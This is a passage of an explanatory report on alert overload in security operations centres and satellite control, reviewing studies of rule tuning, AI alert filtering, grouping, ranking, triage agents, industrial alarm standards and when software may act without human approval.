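People who join a cyber exercise know that an attack is coming, which makes it much easier to notice. Goldberg and Waltz cite research in which participants who knew when to expect a signal performed better at those times, although the signal had not changed. The controllers in Hagl's study knew which attacks to look for, and each simulated aircraft had a 30% or 40% chance of being involved in one.

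Forewarning also changes how people interpret an ambiguous fault. In the earlier example, intrusions caused one in 500 satellite anomalies, and a suspicious login raised the chance of an intrusion to only about 9%. An operator in an exercise might reasonably assume that half the anomalies are attacks, in which case the same login would raise the chance to 98%. A team could therefore diagnose every attack in an exercise and still treat a real one as a fault.

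Announced exercises are still useful for practising the decisions a team makes after recognising an attack, such as whether to isolate a computer during a pass. To test recognition, an organiser can schedule several ordinary shifts, tell operators that any of them might contain a fault, an attack or neither, and leave most free of attacks. This takes much more staff time than a single dramatic exercise. Planting test alerts during live operations would be more realistic still, but would require someone ready to step in.

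## Designing alerts and automation around operator capacity

A debriefing may lead to a software requirement, such as an alert list that keeps its order while an operator sends commands. Designers can also change which alerts operators see and how they see them, although any such change can hide an attack. They can fix the rule that raises an alert, filter the rule's output, group related alerts, rank those that remain, explain each alert better, or send alerts to a machine instead of a person.

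Few researchers have tested such changes in working SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues sorted 87 studies of AI alert screening into three tiers of evidence.

| Evidence | Filtering | Ranking and triage | Grouping | Language models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real SOC data or deployment | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Public test data or detailed simulation | 6 | 19 | 29 | 11 | 65 |
| Limited data or simple simulation | 0 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 13 |

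Even the top tier includes a vendor's trial of its own product, a preprint about analysts' use of a chatbot, and the NCSA alert count, which tested no intervention. Members of the survey team co-authored four of the other six studies. One of the remaining two, by Ghadermazi and colleagues, used real alerts but only simulated their assignment to analysts.

### Fix the rule

*Ruling the Unruly* examined 30 million alerts from two customers of a commercial SOC. A minority of the rules raised most of the alerts. One noisy rule raised an alert whenever someone requested the administration page of ColdFusion, a web platform. Most of its false alerts concerned servers that did not run ColdFusion. The researchers' version raises an alert only if the server's reply grants access. They also recommend limiting a rule to one alert per pair of machines in a given period, and adding exceptions for harmless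 software that behaves like malware.

An analyst at the SOC rewrote some of the noisiest rules along these lines. Over 27 days of live use, the new rules raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the old ones, a 98% reduction, which implies a fall from about 6,300 alerts a day to about 130. On a public set of recorded attacks, the new rules still detected every type of successful attack that the old ones had. However, the live trial did not measure missed attacks, and a SOC whose original rules were less noisy would gain less.

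The new rules ignore most failed attempts, even though an intruder might be making them from inside the network. A failed login from a stranger on the internet rarely matters, but one from the company's own database server may mean that someone has taken over the server. A SOC should therefore keep alerts for failed attempts by internal machines. Exceptions are even riskier. For example, one suggested exception ignores web requests that contain a line of text specific to a legitimate networking product, and an intruder who knew this could add the same line to their own requests.

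Age alone is a poor reason to retire a rule. Some SOCs do this, but the study found that old rules still helped to detect incidents.

### Filter the alerts

A filter closes alerts after the rules have raised them. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes one at Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. The filter uses what analysts did with similar alerts, both recently and over a longer period, to estimate how likely they are to open an investigation into a new one, and closes the alert if the likelihood is low enough. Over six months it closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

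The software may have closed about 5,700 alerts that an analyst would have investigated, or 31 a day. This estimate assumes that the 1.36% rate is the share of such alerts that the software closed, and that analysts would have investigated 13% of the live alerts, as they had in the development data. The number of missed incidents was probably much smaller, because analysts put about five alerts into each investigation and the other alerts could still have revealed the problem.

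The filter is also judged against what analysts did, which is not always what they should have done. If tired analysts close travel alerts unread, the filter will learn to close them too. Analysts then stop seeing those alerts, so they make no new decisions that could correct it. The filter would keep closing them even after those analysts had left, including any raised by an intruder signing in through a popular VPN.

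### Group related alerts

Suppose the São Paulo login, a new mail-forwarding rule and a large download each set off an alert. Each could be innocent, but together they look like a theft. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes systems that link such alerts in a graph, so that an analyst can investigate them as one incident. Grouping also shortens the queue, and could have reduced the 1,069 alerts from one intruder's login attempts at the NCSA to a single item.

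None of the 30 grouping studies in Ndichu and colleagues' survey had evidence from a working SOC. The closest field results come from software that groups similar alerts to filter them. *Carbon Filter* (2024), which its makers have deployed for customers, clusters alerts by the commands that ran on a computer. It removed 82% of false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1% of malicious ones. If it performed as well at the NCSA, where one alert in 13,000 was real, only about one in 2,300 of the remaining alerts would be real.

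DeepCASE, another system in the survey, groups alerts by the events that preceded them so that an analyst can label each group once. It cut analysts' work by about 90% in tests that included a real company's data. But a single label can cover thousands of alerts, so it could hide an attack. An intruder might surround a malicious action with harmless ones until the sequence resembles a group that analysts have already dismissed. Grouping alerts by time has the opposite weakness, because it may never connect the steps of an attack if the intruder waits three weeks between them.

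### Rank the queue

Risk-based alerting, which users of Splunk's software made popular, ranks alerts by what else has happened to the same computer or account. In the first systematic test of the method, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored each alert on five features:

- the severity that the rule's writer gave it
- the number of other alerts nearby in time on the same machine
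- the number of different rules that those alerts came from
- how rarely this type of alert occurs
- whether it comes at irregular intervals, since harmless automated tasks tend to be regular

They tested the scores on eight sets of alerts, from one company's network and four test networks. The scores ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone and 50% for a random order. If those averages held for the 13,800 alerts that reached the NCSA's analysts each day, a typical real alert would have about 1,100 false ones ahead of it, compared with 3,900 when ranked by severity alone, and nine people would still struggle to reach it.

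The field evidence is anecdotal. Uetz and colleagues cite organisations that reported 80% fewer alerts, or a rise in the share of true alerts from 7% to 33%, but nobody had independently checked these reports. More elaborate software does not necessarily rank alerts better. *CT0* (2026) tested a specialised AI model by having it choose a quarter of the alert groups in a test set for review. Its choices included only 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks, whereas ranking by the number of alerts captured 42.4% and a random choice would have captured about 25%. The model's input was little more than the name of the rule and a rough count.

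Counting did better because the attacks in that test were noisy. The main weakness of ranking by volume or variety is that it depends on such noise. An attacker who logs in once with the correct password and reads the mail may set off a single common alert, which will be ranked near the bottom.

### Explain the alert

Analysts often reach the right verdict without knowing why it is right. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 analysts at a European SOC on six cases from the SOC's own records. They had 30 minutes and their usual tools, and were told to justify each decision in writing. They classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%), but gave a valid reason in only 22.

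In one case, developers had set off an alert with traffic that a firewall rule specifically allowed. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one of them could explain why. Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the SOC's database of machines. Neither experience nor confidence predicted how well analysts explained their decisions.

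The gap may be smaller in ordinary work. Five minutes per case left little time for writing, and an analyst may recognise a pattern without being able to describe it. But the 83% is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers classed four of the six cases as false alarms, so an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%.

An alert that showed the machine's owner and purpose, and the firewall rule that allowed the traffic, would have supplied most of the missing reasons, though the study did not test such a display. An explanation can also make an attack look familiar. For example, the note "This machine runs scheduled scans" would reassure an analyst even if an intruder had taken over the scanner.

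### Route it to a person or a machine

The last choice is who investigates. A triage agent that can answer only "malicious" or "benign" has to guess when the evidence is limited. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) adds two other answers, "uncertain" and "requires further investigation", the second of which triggers one more search of the logs. The agent was significantly more accurate than the same language model asked directly for a verdict, though the test used a single invented alert and two half-hour extracts from one web server's logs.

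The "uncertain" answers and the "benign" verdicts that rest on an empty search are the natural ones to send to a person. Empty searches often led the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested to dismiss real attacks.

### What industrial alarm standards offer

Refineries and power stations met alarm overload decades ago. In 1994, two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion. Engineers later wrote two widely used guides to alarm design, EEMUA 191 from a British-based association of industrial companies and ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation. Their benchmarks for one operator are roughly these:

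| Alarms per operator | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 1 in ten minutes (about 150 a day) | Acceptable |
| 2 in ten minutes (about 300 a day) | The most an operator can manage |
| More than 10 in ten minutes | An alarm flood |

With two analysts on duty around the clock at the NCSA, each would have received about 48 alerts every ten minutes, nearly five times the threshold for a flood. Even the rate considered acceptable in industry, six alerts an hour, may be too high for a SOC, because an analyst who spent ten minutes on each would have no spare time. That rate is workable only if most responses take much less than ten minutes.

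The most useful idea in the standards is that every alarm must require a timely response from the operator. If there is nothing to do, the message belongs in a log or a report. The submarine technician's alerts that never clear and the NCSA's warnings about weak encryption on systems that nobody could change would both fail this test. For each alarm, engineers also write down the likely cause, the correct response and the time available. A SOC that did the same for its rules would soon find the ones for which nobody could name a correct response. The standards allow operators to "shelve" a nuisance alarm, but only for a limited time and with a record, which is safer than a suppression filter that everyone forgets.

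Other parts of plant alarm management do not transfer to a SOC, because an intruder, unlike a leaking valve, can choose when to act and adjust their activity to stay below an alarm threshold. Plant engineers can work out which alarms will follow a pump failure and suppress them automatically, leaving only the pump alarm. If a SOC suppressed the alerts that usually follow a harmless scan, an intruder could start a scan to switch those alerts off.

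An intruder can also exploit a target rate. If software hides low-priority alerts to keep each operator below 300 a day, anyone who can trigger 300 alerts that look more important can push the rest out of sight. *RADAMS* (2021) calls such a flood an "informational denial-of-service" attack and proposes choosing alerts according to a model of the operator's attention. A SOC can still use industrial rates to decide how many people it needs. When the rate rises suddenly, though, it is safer to call for help and investigate the flood while someone who isn't handling it keeps checking other alerts.

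### Adapting to the operator's load

Conklin and colleagues propose submarine software that would handle more alerts by itself when the operator is busy. It would estimate the operator's workload from telemetry that the vessel already records, without heart monitors or questionnaires. The design is untested, although they suggest that it could also suit satellite operations.

The software estimates operator load and cyber exposure separately. Load is high if, for example, there is a torpedo in the water, more than 15 other vessels are being tracked, or the submarine has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. Exposure is high when communications with the outside are active. If the submarine is evading a torpedo at depth with no outside connection, load is high and exposure is low, so the software would hold back minor alerts. It would show more of them during a routine communications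 session, when load is low and exposure is high.

The software also estimates the risk of each alert that an AI system has analysed, then chooses one of four depths of review:

| Depth | What happens |
|---|---|
| d0 | The software handles the alert and keeps a record |
| d1 | The operator checks the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning |
| d2 | The operator checks all of the reasoning |
| d3 | Specialists on shore take over, if the submarine can reach them |

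The software shows the operator less as load rises. To guard against complacency, Conklin and colleagues require an audit log of everything it hides and regular forced review of a sample. They present their central claim, that telemetry can predict how well a person reviews alerts, as a hypothesis that experiments could disprove.

The main danger is that an intruder may be able to increase the operator's load. The design offers some protection, because high load raises the threshold only for low-value alerts and high exposure lowers it again. But an attack made of unremarkable steps is designed to look low-value. The paper is also inconsistent about alert volume. It excludes the volume of non-cyber alerts from its list of load signals, partly because an adversary might influence it, yet its estimate of the operator's capacity includes "the alert volume itself". If more alerts lowered that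 estimate, an intruder could trigger harmless alerts to hide a real one.

Satellites present a harder version of this problem. A contact window raises load and exposure together, because the operator is busiest exactly when the link to the spacecraft is open. The separation between the two estimates, which makes the submarine design attractive, would therefore help less. On the other hand, a ground station usually stays in touch with its SOC even when the satellite is out of reach, so an alert that the operator has no time for can go to someone else. A satellite company could use each sign of load differently:

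| Sign of load | Could an intruder cause it? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled pass | No, but an attack could be timed for it | Send alerts to a SOC analyst for those ten minutes |
| Planned manoeuvre | Rarely | Put a second person on the shift |
| Spacecraft fault | Possibly | Show more alerts about command computers, not fewer |
| Surge in alerts | Yes, easily | Call for help and investigate the surge |

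These responses all keep every alert visible to someone, but they also need a second person, and a small company may not have one on duty overnight.

### A satellite interface that reduced workload

Better interfaces can free some operator capacity without hiding information. *A Case for User-Centered Design in Satellite Command and Control* (2021) describes the design and testing of a new control interface for the US Air Force. Over nearly three years, researchers worked with more than 60 operators from more than 20 satellite missions. They analysed the operators' tasks to find the main sources of workload, interviewed them, and asked them to critique sketches and prototypes.

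Many of the old systems grouped telemetry by subsystem, such as power or temperature, so operators could need dozens of windows for one task. The new interface put the readings for each task on one page, with an overall status that operators could trace to the faulty part.

Twelve active-duty operators tested both interfaces in a simulator. They had all used the old one for at least 18 months and had less than 90 minutes' training on the new one. They flew three passes with each interface: a health check, a set of routine commands and an unexpected fault. Half started with the new interface.

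| Measure | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, mean of all passes | 20.2 | 12.0 |
| NASA-TLX, health check, mean | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| NASA-TLX, routine commands, median | 13.3 | 7.5 |
| NASA-TLX, unexpected fault, median | 33.2 | 11.1 |
| Time to diagnose the fault, mean | 24.8 seconds | 8.4 seconds |
| Failed passes, of 36 | 2 | 0 |

Every difference in workload was significant except for the health check. One operator failed with the old interface because they never noticed the fault. The other sent corrections without first enabling commands, so none reached the satellite.

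The researchers concluded that the new interface improved situation awareness, but they inferred this from how quickly operators opened the correct checklist, without freezing the simulation to ask them what they knew. They also acknowledged that the scenarios were too easy. Workload was low even with the old interface, nobody handled two satellites at once, and there were no security alerts. The study therefore does not show how either interface performs when an operator is overloaded.

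Workload and situation awareness do not always change together. In *Impacts of 3D visualizations and virtual reality in display designs* (2025), 33 people monitored a simulated satellite as it approached a piece of debris. Three-dimensional pictures helped them understand the situation and predict what would happen next, but made no difference to their workload. In the Air Force project, workload analysis did not identify ground equipment as a major burden, but operators said in interviews that they needed to see its status to understand what was going on. The status of ground equipment may be the most valuable information on the screen for anyone trying to distinguish a spacecraft fault from an intrusion.

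### When software may act without approval

Sometimes waiting for a person does more harm than a mistaken action. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *D* the damage an intruder could do while the software waits for an answer, and *W* the harm from acting against an innocent user. Acting at once is better when

$$p > \frac{W}{W + D}$$

Suppose a half-hour wait would let an intruder do damage worth 20 hours of staff time.

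| Action | Harm if wrong | Minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|
| End a login session | 0.1 hours | 0.5% |
| Isolate an office computer | 4 hours | 17% |
| Isolate a command computer during a pass | 200 hours | 91% |

An intruder on a command computer could do much more than 20 hours' damage, which would lower the last threshold. A company might also raise the first one, because at 0.5% the software would log out 199 innocent users for every thief. The calculation still shows why one confidence threshold cannot suit every action.

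Four rules follow for a satellite company:

1. **Prefer actions that staff can undo quickly.** Ending a session qualifies, and deleting a file without a copy does not. Somebody on the shift must have the authority and the means to reverse the action, and the team should rehearse doing so.
2. **Limit the total damage.** The software might disable at most three accounts an hour, and never isolate the main and backup command computers together. Otherwise an intruder could fake suspicious activity on both and let the defence cut off the satellite.
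3. **Check the software's confidence against its record.** If only 70% of its "95% confident" verdicts turn out to be correct, the threshold should use 70%. The company should check this separately for rare situations, such as the rescue of a failing spacecraft.
4. **Decide in advance what happens when nobody answers.** Defender's pending approvals expire after seven days and leave the file alone, which is too late for an intruder who needs an hour. For a suspicious office login, the default could be to end the session after five minutes. For a command computer during a pass, it could be to keep the link open, block new logins and phone a second person.

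Permission to act need not include permission to close alerts, which was the main reason that automatic containment lost attacks in the response simulation.

### Close low-risk alerts unseen or sample them

No team can review every alert its software closes. If a SOC's software closes 1,000 alerts a day, reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 167 hours. Reviewing a random 2% would take three hours and 20 minutes, but any given attack among the closed alerts would have only a 2% chance of being in the sample.

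Random sampling is therefore more useful for measuring how often the software makes mistakes than for catching them, and it takes a long time to measure rare ones. After 30 days, the team would have checked 600 alerts. If it had found no attacks, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 200, or five missed attacks a day. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the team would have to check about 30,000 alerts without finding an attack, which would take four years.

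The team can get more from the same 20 reviews a day by choosing half of the alerts deliberately and half at random. Suppose 50 of the closed alerts concern accounts that can command a satellite. If the team reviewed ten of those and ten drawn at random from the whole set, a wrongly closed alert about a command account would have a 21% chance of review, while the chance for the others would halve to 1%. The team could also target alerts that the software closed after a search that found nothing, those just below its threshold and those from new rules. Half of the reviews must stay random because an intruder who learned which alerts the team checked would avoid triggering them, and because only a random sample gives an unbiased error rate.

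Reviewers should judge each alert before seeing the software's verdict, because "benign" verdicts strongly swayed analysts in Microsoft's trial. Planted test alerts would speed up the measurement. The reviews can wait until after a pass, but not for long, because any attack they uncover is still in progress.

It is reasonable for software to close an alert without human review when it has positive evidence of a harmless cause and a mistake would do little damage. An alert about a scan by the company's own scanner, at its scheduled time and against its usual targets, meets both conditions. An alert about an unfamiliar login to an account that can command a satellite fails the second, however confident the software is that the login is harmless. Such logins are probably rare enough for a person to check every one.
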